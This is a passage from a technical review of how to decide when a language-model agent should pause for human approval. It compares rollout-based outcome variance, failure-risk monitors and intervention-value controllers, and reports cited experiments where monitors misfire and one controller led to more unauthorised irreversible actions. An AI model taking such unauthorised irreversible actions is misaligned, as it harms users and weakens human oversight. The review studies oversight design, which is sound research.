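Poorly chosen thresholds were not the main reason the simple rules fell short. The researchers set the thresholds in a rehearsal where an undertrained copy of the agent asked the normal agent for help. Setting them with full knowledge of the test results made little difference in most environments, while replacing the simple rules with specially trained ones brought large gains in ten environments. Among the trained rules, those based on the situation itself usually did better than those based only on the agent's internal signals. A single number with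 a threshold, whether it measures confidence or variance, may be too crude to decide when an agent needs help.

### High contrast is not the same as danger

How critical a state is can also be a misleading sign of danger. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes a car following another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides. Holding its speed is safe and any other action could cause a crash, so the contrast in *Q* is high even though nothing is wrong. When a crash is already unavoidable, every action has a similar *Q*, so the contrast is low.

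The measure was tested in a search for failures of a simulated driving program. When the search favoured states with high contrast, the crashes it found were preceded by only slightly more unsafe moments than those found by a search based on the distance to the car in front. A classifier trained on human judgements of danger did better. In one scenario, the median share of unsafe moments was 32% with the classifier, compared with 21% with the distance-based search.

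Weighting actions by the agent's own policy handles the first case for an approval gate, as it does for the driver on an empty road. The unavoidable crash is harder because, although a pause is pointless if nobody can prevent the crash, a person may have options that the agent lacks, such as shutting down a process or restoring a backup. The contrast between the agent's own actions doesn't account for those options.

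### No direct test on language-model agents

No published experiment appears to have used outcome variance across rollouts to decide when a language-model agent should wait for human approval. The closest work, HULA and Shen and colleagues' supervisor for language-model agents, involved no human approvers. A direct test would need real reviewers who could allow or reject an action. It would also need a comparison group in which the agent paused just as often but at random steps, because random calls did so well on YRC-Bench.

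## How can the spread be estimated for a language-model agent, and at what cost?

HULA could learn its variance estimates from repeated attempts at the same small grid. But a language-model agent often gets a task it has never attempted, so it needs rollouts to estimate the spread. These can come from a copy of the environment, a model that predicts the environment's responses, or continuations that the agent writes itself.

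### Copying the environment

The most faithful rollouts run real software in a copy of the environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such copies to train coding agents, and requires that any fixed sequence of actions have the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. A code repository in a sandbox comes close to meeting this requirement, because the sandbox holds the files, the installed packages and the tests.

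Even these copies sometimes give inconsistent test results, because some tests depend on timing or order and others contact outside services that change. Li and colleagues ran the known solution to each candidate task three times and dropped the task if its test results varied, which removed 6.8% of one collection and 9.4% of another. Researchers can exclude such tasks, but an approval gate has to work on whatever task the user gives the agent. On a task with unreliable tests, rollout outcomes would differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

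In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) copied entire desktops by saving and resetting a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The restored and live versions differed in fewer than 1% of states in completed tasks, mostly in details such as adverts and page colours. But they had to leave out nine tasks that needed Google Drive credentials or ran into websites' bot detection.

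Live services are hard to copy because most of the relevant information sits on other people's machines. A snapshot of the agent's computer does not include a recipient's inbox or a bank's records. If ten rollouts each send an email through the live mail server, the recipient gets ten emails. Blocking the emails prevents this, but then no reply arrives, and the rest of the task may depend on the reply. A payment company's test mode can accept a fake charge but can't show whether the customer would have disputed a real one. Nobody can make a customer forget a message before the next rollout, either.

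Recordings of past exchanges help only a little. Li and colleagues recorded the web requests that each known solution made, along with the responses, and replayed those responses during training. They excluded a task if it sent a request that didn't match the recording. An approval gate's rollouts would often send unmatched requests, since they try actions that nobody has taken yet.

A copy can also leave out the people who make an outcome good or bad. In the cloud-storage example, software could copy the company's folders, and the agent could archive one of the two similarly named projects in one rollout and the other in a second. Both rollouts would end with an archived project, and the copy would not include the team that still needs the live project's files. The returns would differ only if the scoring program had some other sign of which project was live, such as recent edits.

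### Predicting how the environment responds

A world model predicts the state that would follow an action, so it doesn't need a copy of the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes three ways to build one. Developers can train a language model on recorded actions and results, prompt an existing language model to make the predictions, or have a language model write a program that simulates the environment.

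The survey reports that trained models can predict a single step with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments such as a simulated household. But each prediction in a rollout builds on the one before. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, about 74% of 30-step rollouts would be free of mistakes. People's replies are harder to predict than the contents of a file system because a person can usually reply in more than one plausible way.

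*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that prompted models had more trouble with whole tasks than with single steps. Three models chose the true next state from two options 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Their plans for complete tasks matched the real procedure in only 50% to 65% of cases, rising to 85% to 95% when the software gave them a relevant tutorial. The models are now old, and newer ones may well score higher, but the gap still matters because outcome variance depends on how tasks end.

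Random prediction errors make the spread across rollouts larger than it should be, while consistent errors can hide a real difference, for example if the world model predicts that every command will work.

### Continuations the agent writes itself

An agent can also use its own language model as the world model. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested how much this adds. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and planning software that could compute the exact best action. At each of 1,590 decisions, three language models rated four possible actions, with or without a note on each action's outcome.

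Notes with the true result raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 points. Notes that the model wrote itself changed that share by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. In one case, an agent was already at a bin that held the CD it needed, so going to the bin would do nothing. The model, Llama-8B, predicted that the move would reveal the CD. This prediction raised the model's rating of the move from 6.82 to 7.47, which put it ahead of picking up the CD.

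Llama-8B described 86% of failed actions as though they had worked. The two larger models predicted failures mostly at decisions where they had already ranked the failing action last. If an agent's predictions mainly repeat its existing ranking of actions, their spread is little more than another measure of its confidence. Predictions from a different model can add information. Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it was given notes from the larger Qwen-27B.

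Over whole tasks, self-simulation raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true observations (88.8%), even though two thirds of the objects the model predicted were not there. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place accounted for 6.0 of the 9.0 points gained. The simulations therefore seem to have worked largely as reminders, which can improve an agent's choices without making its predictions reliable enough for an approval gate.

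### Accurate rollouts still need a good judge

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an exact copy of their environment, where they could try an action before taking it. The tasks included navigating rooms and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to simulate actions first made the results worse. Some agents replanned repeatedly without making progress, and others misread what the simulation showed.

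These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use simulations better. An approval gate also avoids part of the problem because ordinary software would decide when to run rollouts and would calculate their variance, though something would still have to score each rollout.

Scoring may be the harder part, judging by Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. At each step their agent proposed three actions, and the same language model, acting as a judge, chose one. With tutorials and up to 50 steps per task, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 57.4% of everyday computer tasks when the judge saw no rollouts. It completed 57.5% to 58.0% when the judge saw real screenshots from one to three steps ahead, which is not a significant improvement. Without tutorials, screenshots from two steps ahead raised the completion rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

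The researchers then had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, look for the causes of 2,116 failures in which the judge had seen real future screenshots. The most common cause it found was a wrong belief about whether the task was complete. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks come with tests. Few everyday tasks do, so a model would usually have to judge whether each rollout succeeded, and its mistakes would affect the variance.

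### The estimator, step by step

If the rollouts and scores are usable, the variance of all the returns estimates total variance. Between-action variance is a better guide to whether the next choice matters, but it takes more work to estimate.

1. Sample *k* next actions from the agent's policy at the saved state. Keep any repeats, because they reflect how often the agent would choose each action.
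2. After each action *i*, run *n* continuations to the end of the task.
3. Average the *n* returns for each action to get *R̄*ᵢ, an estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*ᵢ).
4. Calculate the variance of these averages, *U* = (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ (*R̄*ᵢ − *R̄*)², where *R̄* is the average of all the returns.
5. Calculate the variance of the returns for each action separately, dividing by *n* − 1, and average the results over the actions to get *W*.
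6. Subtract the noise. The estimate of between-action variance is *U* − *W*/*n*.

The last step is necessary because average returns over a few rollouts usually differ between actions even when the actions are equally good. If the returns after an action have variance σ², the average of *n* of them has variance σ²/*n* around the true value.

In state B, both actions succeed half the time, so all of the variance, 0.25, is within-action. With *n* = 4, *U* averages 0.25/4, or about 0.06, so without the correction, software would report a nonexistent difference between the actions. In state A, where one action is much better, *U* averages 0.16 + 0.09/4, or about 0.18. Subtracting *W*/*n* corrects these averages to 0 for state B and 0.16 for state A.

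Individual estimates still vary after the correction. With five actions and four rollouts of each, the estimates for B have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Eight rollouts of each action reduce this to about 0.02. Some estimates will be negative, which means the rollouts gave no evidence of a difference.

Extra rollouts don't help if all the sampled actions are the same. In A, five samples all produce the same action one time in 16, and the estimate is then close to zero. An agent that chooses one of two actions 98% of the time produces five identical samples about 90% of the time.

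Language models can also word the same action in several ways, which wastes rollouts. Mei and colleagues had the model remove equivalent actions before simulating the rest. An estimator that did this would have to weight each remaining action by how often the agent had proposed it in any wording.

### What it costs to check every step

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and at each step the software samples five actions and runs eight rollouts for each, making 40 rollouts per step. Rollouts from the first step last 30 steps, those from the second last 29, and so on. The total is 40 × (30 + 29 + … + 1) = 40 × 465 = 18,600 simulated steps for a 30-step task. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the total.

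The table shows how the number of rollouts per action affects the cost and the average *U* before the correction. The true between-action variance is 0.16 in A and zero in B.

| Rollouts per action | Average *U* in A | Average *U* in B | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2,325 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 9,300 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 18,600 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 37,200 |

With one rollout per action, A and B look identical on average. The software can't correct for the noise either, because measuring the noise requires at least two rollouts of the same action.

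Running the 40 rollouts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. If each step takes 20 seconds, the task itself takes 10 minutes, and the agent spends another 2 hours and 35 minutes waiting for rollouts. Even then, 40 rollouts have about a 96% chance of missing a loss that happens once in a thousand rollouts.

### Branching at selected steps

The obvious saving is to run rollouts at fewer steps. Li and colleagues' training method branches at no more than four steps in each attempt, which can last up to 50. It scores each step by the agent's uncertainty about its action, measured as entropy, and gives more weight to actions that change things. The score is

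entropy × (1 + 0.6 × action type)

where the action type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a specific test, 0.75 for a terminal command and 1 for an edit. Steps with an entropy of 0.4 or less don't qualify. At each selected step, the software restores the saved state, has the agent take a different action, and runs one continuation. The difference between the return of the original attempt and that of the branch shows how much credit the original action should get.

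The branches increased training from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, but they were worthwhile when copying added little overhead. After equal training time on the same hardware, the agent trained with branches solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained without them. In one timing test, creating and restoring the copies took 36.2 seconds per batch, more than the 28.1 seconds spent running the continuations. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared once the overhead of branching was four times as high.

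An approval gate that checked four evenly spaced steps of the 30-step task, with 40 rollouts at each, would need about 2,500 simulated steps instead of 18,600. But the gate would have to choose which steps to check during the task, whereas the training method ranks them after the attempt. If the gate chose by entropy, it would also never check an action the agent is confidently wrong about.

A gate would need many more rollouts per step than this training method uses. In B, a single rollout of each action gives different returns half the time, although neither action is better. Training can average out these chance differences over as many as 96,000 branches, but a gate has to decide about each step separately.

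### Predicting the outcome of an unfinished attempt

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes Precog-RM, a model that predicts how an attempt will end without running the rest of it. The model converts each action and observation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines these lists into a summary of the attempt so far. It compares this summary with those of earlier attempts at the same task and predicts a higher chance of success if the new attempt looks more like the successes than the failures.

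When the model scored complete attempts, it ranked a random success above a random failure up to 95% of the time. Predicting from partial attempts was harder. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it made an early prediction in 45% of attempts on a customer-service benchmark, and 84% of those predictions were right. On a benchmark of software tool use, it made early predictions in 37% of attempts, and 90% were right. On simulated medical consultations, its early predictions were close to chance.

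On a success-or-failure task, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so predicting *p* would replace the 40 rollouts with one quick calculation. But it can't separate A from B, because a single probability doesn't show how the possible next actions compare.

The predictor could instead shorten rollouts by stopping each one when its outcome seems clear. At the 90% threshold, early stopping saved 20% of steps on the customer-service benchmark and 16% on the tool-use benchmark. Gill and colleagues also used early stopping while training an agent. One setting cut computation by 47.3%, but the trained agent's average success rate was 31.9%, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training.

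Both uses require earlier attempts at the same task, with at least one known success and one known failure. A company whose agent handles thousands of similar refund requests might have something close to this, but an agent tidying a company's cloud storage for the first time would not. The model's training also did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of work, since the model did no better than an untrained version on benchmarks outside that training.

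### Training a fast predictor on branches

Shen and colleagues run the compute-intensive branches during training so the finished system can make decisions without them. Their supervisor intervenes by sending a search agent a short note before its next action.

The software first restores a state *s* from an earlier attempt. The supervisor writes *G* = 4 different notes, and the agent finishes the task twice after each one. It also finishes the task twice with no note. If *R̄*ⱼ is the average score after note *j* and *b* is the average score without a note, the steering priority of the state is

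*q*(*s*) = (1/*G*) Σ |*R̄*ⱼ − *b*|

This is the average change in the score caused by a note, ignoring whether the change is for better or worse.

The supervisor then learns to rank states by this number without running any branches. A prompt asks whether the agent's next action will strongly influence the final outcome, and the supervisor answers with one token, the unit of text that a language model produces at a time. The software compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

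*z* = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

Training raises *z* for states that have a higher steering priority than other states from the same task. When *z* is high enough, the supervisor usually writes a note. The yes-or-no judgement takes about 0.3 seconds, while reasoning about a note and writing it takes about 30 seconds. Checking all 30 steps of a task would therefore take about 9 seconds.

The trained supervisor raised the agent's average score by 6.66 points, intervening an average of 0.93 times per task. Without this training, the same model raised the score by only 1.84 points while intervening about as often. Asking an ordinary language model whether a step is critical therefore seems a weak substitute for training it on branches. But training also improved the notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of better timing.

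Steering priority also has a noise problem like the one in state B. If the agent has an even chance of success and the notes have no effect, the expected value of *q* is still 0.375 when each average uses only two continuations. A state where every note reliably raised a partial-credit score from 0.5 to 0.8 would have a *q* of only 0.3. The supervisor may therefore learn to intervene where outcomes are random as well as where notes help. Subtracting an estimate of the noise or running more continuations should reduce this problem.

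The intervener in these experiments was a newer and stronger AI model than the search agent it supervised. A human approver would know different things and could help at different steps, so the same predictor might stop the agent in the wrong places. Retraining the predictor for human approvers would be difficult because, with Shen and colleagues' settings, training could involve up to about 460,000 notes, far more than any team of reviewers could write. A developer would have to train the predictor on many fewer human decisions or use a model to imitate the reviewers.

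## Does a wide spread mean that intervening would help?

A wide spread of outcomes means that the agent's result is still uncertain, but a person may not be able to improve it. Rollouts show only what happens if the agent carries on alone, and the decision to pause also depends on what would happen if someone stepped in.

### Intervention value

Intervention value is the expected utility if someone intervenes at a decision point, minus the expected utility if the agent continues:

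IV(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, intervene) − *Q*(*s*, continue)

Utility here means the return minus any harm or expense not included in it. If a pause reduces utility by *c* through delay and use of the reviewer's time, the agent should pause when IV(*s*) > *c*.

*DICE* (2026) uses the same definition for AI tutoring. It compares the progress a student is expected to make if the tutor acts and if the tutor does nothing, and estimates both from simulated continuations that a judge scores 1, 0.5 or 0. The same simulator and judge produce both estimates, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call the difference the "advantage" of intervening and use "intervention value" for only the first term, the expected outcome if the intervention happens.

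Suppose the cloud-storage agent has a 50% chance of archiving the right project, and an employee is sure to know which project that is. Asking the employee would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so the intervention value is 0.5. If the agent instead fails half the time because the file server drops its connection, the spread is the same, but the employee can't help, so the intervention value is zero. If the agent lacks permission to archive anything, it always fails and the spread is zero, but someone who can grant permission could raise the chance of success from 0 to 1.

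### Total variance adds nothing to a failure score

Many monitoring systems estimate the probability *f* that the agent will fail, and act when *f* is high. On success-or-failure tasks, *f* determines the total variance, so two states with the same failure probability have the same variance, even if a person could rescue the task in only one of them.

A variance threshold is equivalent to a band of success rates, so a gate with two thresholds on the failure score could make the same decisions. Unlike a variance threshold, it could also stop an agent that is likely to fail without stopping one that is equally likely to succeed.

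The gate needs information about the person to identify which failures a person could prevent, and more accurate probabilities would not provide it. Zhang and colleagues point out that recalibrating a score with a strictly increasing function keeps all the states in the same order. Any threshold rule on the new score therefore matches one that was already available on the old score.

### What a perfect chooser could gain

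Between-action variance says more, provided the reviewer's job is to choose among the agent's own options. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take any of *k* actions, and their *Q* values have a standard deviation of σ, so that σ² is the between-action variance. A reviewer who always picks the best action improves on the agent's average by some amount *G*, and

σ/√(*k* − 1) ≤ *G* ≤ σ√(*k* − 1)

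Samuelson's inequality gives the upper limit. *Some central moments inequalities with applications* (2025) states that no number in any list of *k* numbers can lie more than √(*k* − 1) standard deviations from the list's mean.

The lower limit follows from two bounds. No action lies more than *G* above the mean, and the distances above the mean add up to the same total as the distances below it, so the worst action lies at most (*k* − 1)*G* below the mean. The variance of a list is at most its greatest distance above the mean multiplied by its greatest distance below. Hence σ² ≤ (*k* − 1)*G*², which rearranges to the lower limit.

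With five actions and σ = 0.2, the gain is between 0.1 and 0.4. If four actions succeed 90% of the time and the fifth 40%, the average is 80% and the reviewer gains 0.1. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other four 40%, the average is 50% and the reviewer gains 0.4. The between-action variance is 0.04 in both cases. With two actions, the gain is exactly σ, while with 20 actions and the same σ, it can be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87.

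The limits also rely on the assumption that the agent doesn't favour either action. In the earlier example, where the agent picks one of two actions 98% of the time, the between-action variance is the same whichever action it usually picks. But a perfect chooser would raise the probability of success by 0.016 if the agent usually picks the action that succeeds 90% of the time, and by 0.784 if it usually picks the one that succeeds 10% of the time.

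If the reviewer can reject only one proposal, after which the agent tries one of its other four actions at random, the gain is 0.1 in both five-action examples. This is the full possible gain in the example with one bad action, but only a quarter of it in the example with one good action. Getting the full gain in that example means rejecting every proposal until the agent proposes the good action, which takes two rejections on average and sometimes four.

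Some reviewers can also take over from the agent. The next table uses three of the invented states from earlier to compare a reviewer who picks the better of the agent's two actions with one who takes over and always succeeds.

| State | Total variance | Between-action variance | Failure probability | Gain from picking the better action | Gain from taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one good action, one bad | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
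| B: even odds either way | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: certain failure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a reviewer who takes over, the gain equals the failure probability, so a failure score would be the ideal signal. Between-action variance suits a reviewer who picks an action, since it is zero exactly when that reviewer can gain nothing. Total variance doesn't match the gain for either reviewer.

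### One good move, then the agent plays on

The limits above also assume that the agent carries on as usual after the reviewer's choice. A chess experiment in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) closely matches this assumption. A very strong chess program replaced one of a weak program's moves, and the weak program then finished the game alone against an equally weak opponent. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, the weak program averaged 0.515 without help and 0.512 when the strong program replaced a move at a random point in the game.

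The same help was valuable when it was well timed. At each turn, the helper compared positions after simulated weak moves with positions after its own moves, and stepped in if the difference was large enough. This raised the average to 0.656. A rule that also considered whether a better opportunity might come later reached 0.705. Both rules estimated how much intervening would help, without using the spread of the weak player's results. The second rule also shows that when a reviewer can help only a few times, pausing now gives up a chance to pause later.

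### Facts that the reviewer knows and the simulator does not

If rollouts show which action is best, software can simply take it, as Admoni and colleagues' game agents did. A person adds something by knowing a fact that the rollouts leave out or by doing something the agent can't. This complicates the case for using between-action variance to decide when an agent should pause.

Suppose the simulator has no information about which of the two projects is live, so it treats each as live in half its rollouts. Archiving either project then succeeds half the time. The between-action variance is zero and the total variance is 0.25, as in B, where help was useless. But an employee who knows which project is live would raise the success rate from 50% to 100%.

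Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive what such knowledge is worth in a choice between two actions. Let *D* be the difference between the actions' expected utilities once the fact is known. Learning the fact before choosing is worth

½(E|*D*| − |E[*D*]|)

Here *D* is +1 if one project is live and −1 if the other is. Its average absolute value is 1 and its average is 0, so learning which project is live is worth 0.5. In the file-server example *D* is always 0, so learning more is worth 0.

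Within-action variance can therefore come from luck as well as from facts that the reviewer knows. HULA's expert knew such facts in the grid world with a limited view. Software could separate the two sources, but only if the agent had identified the open question. It would run both actions assuming one project is live, run both again assuming the other is live, and compare the actions within each set.

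### Same risk, different value

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an oversight system loses by basing its decisions on failure risk. They used two small language-model agents in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Their software replayed each recorded attempt up to a decision point, checked that every step matched the original, and then ran each alternative from there: the agent continued, an expert took over for the rest of the task, or the task ended. The expert was a planning program built into the environment.

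A branch's utility was 1 for success or −1 for failure, minus 0.01 per step and 0.05 for calling the expert. Quitting had a utility of 0. The researchers trained controllers on some of these branches and tested them on others. A trained controller's only input was the history of the attempt, and it ran no simulations. Its regret was the utility of the best branch minus the utility of the branch it chose, averaged over the test decisions.

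The central experiment kept the same 26 input features and the same learning method, and changed only what the controller learned to predict.

| Prediction | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| Utility if the agent continued | 0.451 |
| Utility with the expert minus utility without | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| Utility if the expert took over | 0.094 |
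| Utility with the expert and utility without, predicted separately | 0.069 |

Predicting the expert's utility instead of the agent's failure cut regret by about four fifths. A second set of decision points, mostly in the middle of tasks, gave a similar result, with regret falling from 0.295 to 0.098. Using the difference between the expert's and the agent's utilities did slightly worse than using the expert's utility alone, probably because quitting was also an option. When both the agent and the expert would fail, the difference is close to zero, which doesn't indicate that quitting is best.

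High-risk decisions show why the failure score did so badly. When the predicted risk was above 0.7, calling the expert was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed across the whole range, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating the agent's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret from acting on it stayed at 0.318.

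The study did not test outcome variance, but it made a related comparison. It searched for the best rule that divides the failure score into three ranges and assigns any action to each. These rules include intervening only when risk is middling, which is what a variance threshold does. Even when the rule was chosen using the test results, its regret was 0.275, compared with 0.110 for a controller that used all the features. A variance gate built on the same score could not have beaten 0.275. A gate built on real rollouts might, since it would estimate the failure probability more accurately, but it still would not distinguish cases the expert could rescue from those it couldn't.

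The advantage held in a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, in which a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, took over when called. A controller that acted on failure risk called GPT-5.4 in 48% of tasks and had a success rate of 37%. The controller trained on intervention outcomes called it in 35% of tasks and had a success rate of 45%. The success rate was 40% when GPT-5.4 was called in every task and 24% when it was never called.

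Gains were small where the help was weak. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the intervention had the same model answer again with a tool. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA reduction could be due to chance. When the researchers substituted help that always gave the right answer, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but barely changed on HotpotQA. They caution that when help never fails, a controller needs only the probability that the model will fail without it, so the remaining gain in that test reflects better estimation of that probability.

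Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their strong results come mainly from ALFWorld. The test with GPT-5.4 also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better-timed handoffs and how much from better decisions about when to quit. The best controller scored only 0.030 higher on their utility measure than giving up on every task at the first decision.

### When intervening does damage

The helpers in those household experiments finished the task themselves. Help that interrupts the agent and then leaves it to continue can turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, set out when this makes an intervention harmful overall. Let *f* be the agent's failure rate when it works alone, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate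 changes by

*fr* − (1 − *f*)*d*

which is positive when *f* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). (The paper writes this as *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*), with *p* for the failure rate.) The condition is simple bookkeeping, since it holds exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. It becomes useful if a small trial can supply the three numbers before anyone turns the intervention on for everyone.

The researchers tried this with a small critic model that predicted whether an attempt would fail. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time without intervention, so intervening should have helped slightly. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings did raise the success rate, from 5.8% to 8.6%. However,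 the estimate of *d* is based on very few cases, because the agent succeeded without intervention in only about 11% of the trial tasks.

Results were very different where agents usually succeeded. The critic predicted failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it rated a random failure as riskier than a random success about 94% of the time. Yet on HotpotQA, undoing actions on its advice cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 points with the same critic.

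All the disruptions on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. In one case, an agent knew which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic interrupted and the agent started searching instead. The search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of attempts that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

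Better timing would have had a limited benefit. In tests with a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, success fell from 57% to 51% when the critic decided when to intervene, and to 49% when the software intervened equally often but at random. The researchers calculated that intervening only in attempts that were going to fail would raise success by 4 to 8 points, less than an agent could gain by making two complete attempts and keeping the better one.

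Jain and Vedam trace the same problem to what happens after the alarm. In their example, an agent fails half the time, and a monitor catches 90% of failures while raising false alarms on 10% of successes. Each alarm starts a fresh attempt. The monitor is always 90% accurate, but it lowers the success rate by 5 points if fresh attempts always fail, makes no difference if they succeed 10% of the time, and raises the success rate by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time. Jain and Vedam also found that a restart rule chosen because it raised one coding model's score by 2.29 points lowered another model's by 42.29 points.

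*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) ran 128,340 branches from saved states of simulated robot arms. It evaluated monitors on five standard measures of accuracy and timing, and then on whether stopping and resetting the robot after an alarm reduced the cost of finishing a task. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on the standard measures and none of the 15 on cost. One monitor, which measured how much eight sampled actions disagreed, raised false alarms on only 2.3% of successful attempts, but using it still cost slightly more than never intervening. False alarms mattered so much because a reset cost ten times as much as a typical successful attempt, and because the main robots failed in only 11% to 14% of attempts.

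The robot experiments also include a clear case in which outcomes had zero variance but intervening could still help. When the researchers removed the artificial noise from 61 failed attempts and let the robot continue from each saved state, it failed every time. A fixed recovery routine, in which the robot paused, let go and pulled back before resuming, could rescue 31 of the 61 attempts.

Too many interventions can undo the benefit of good ones. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used simulated phone-style tasks to compare asking the user, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one at 1,036 decision points, then trained a controller on the results. When the controller overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, the agent's score fell by 0.07. When it left the decision to the agent after choosing the same kind of action three times in a row,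 it overrode the agent at 23% of decision points and the score rose by 0.03. Each training example measured one override followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so the training data did not show the effect of many overrides in a row. Even the version with fewer overrides led to more unauthorised irreversible actions, and Liu and colleagues do not present it as an improvement in safety.

### From software interveners to human approval

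Asking for approval disrupts an agent less than most of these interventions. Vasudev and colleagues' software undid an action or added a warning every time it intervened. A person who approves an action does neither, so an attempt that was going to succeed continues unchanged after a delay. The reviewer can do damage only by rejecting an action that was fine.

That could change the calculation a lot. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject an action in 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded, and half of those attempts then fail, so the disruption rate *d* is 2.5%. If *r* is still 12%, reviews raise the success rate whenever the agent fails more than 17% of the time. In the ALFWorld trial, that threshold was 82%. The 5% and one-half are invented, and the real figures depend on how carefully people review.

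A rejection is much closer to what the critic did, because the agent loses the action it had chosen and has to find another. When the software undid actions without showing the agent the critic's message, success on HotpotQA was 1 to 2 points lower than with the message, for both agents tested. A rejection without an explanation may therefore be as disruptive as the critic's alarms, particularly early in a task.

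People can also offer more than the critic, which had no information about the task beyond the attempt itself. The employee can reject archiving one project and name the other instead. This should raise *r*, but only at gates that let the reviewer give a reason. A reviewer can give permission, supply missing facts or tell the agent to stop, and the agent's own rollouts include none of this help.

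The large gains in Zhang and colleagues' household experiments are a poor guide to what human approval would achieve, because the expert or GPT-5.4 took over completely. Their test in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, is a better guide, because the helper supplied three correct actions and the agent then continued alone. Training on intervention outcomes reduced regret there from 0.245 to 0.169, a smaller but reliable gain. In another test, the expert took only two or three steps before the attempt ended. Predicting only the expert's results worked no better than predicting the agent's failure, but a controller that predicted both the expert's utility and the agent's did better. This suggests that when help is brief, a gate needs to estimate how the agent would do alone as well as what the help would add.

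Measuring intervention value with real reviewers would require data from many decisions. A developer could randomly choose whether to ask for approval at each of a sample of decision points and compare how the tasks ended, but single outcomes are noisy. When Liu and colleagues repeated their measurements twice, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Jain and Vedam had five recorded attempts at each task and compared continuing with restarting at several moments in each, but none of the 103 comparisons they could make met their standard of evidence. A developer could realistically estimate the value of approval only for broad groups of decisions, such as all deletions or all steps with high between-action variance.

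## Can the rollouts agree while the agent is wrong?

All the rollouts from a decision point can end the same way and be wrong. Sometimes this is visible in the scores, as in state C, where every rollout fails and a gate could detect the problem from the mean. But rollouts also share whatever the agent overlooks or misreads, so running more of them doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

### The right action may never come up

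Each rollout draws its next action from the agent's own policy. If that policy almost never takes the action that would rescue the task, nearly all the rollouts will fail, though in different ways.

In *PIVOTOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how rare the right action can be in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a planner with full knowledge of the house can find the shortest way to finish a task from any point. They called a turn pivotal if the agent's action made the shortest remaining route longer or made the task impossible. Three Qwen3 models each tried 140 tasks. Of their 262 failures, 155 contained a pivotal turn, and the first one came early, at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30, depending on the model.

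The researchers then took the 72 failures of this kind by the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, and replayed each several times from its first pivotal turn.

| Change made in the replay | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Agent chooses again at the pivotal turn | 6.9% |
| Planner's action forced at the pivotal turn | 59.0% |
| Planner's action forced at a random later turn (51 failures) | 17.2% |
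| Mistake kept, planner's action forced at the next two turns | 58.3% |

Letting the agent choose again, as a gate's rollouts would, made no real difference. The agent had given its mistaken action a median probability of 0.999.

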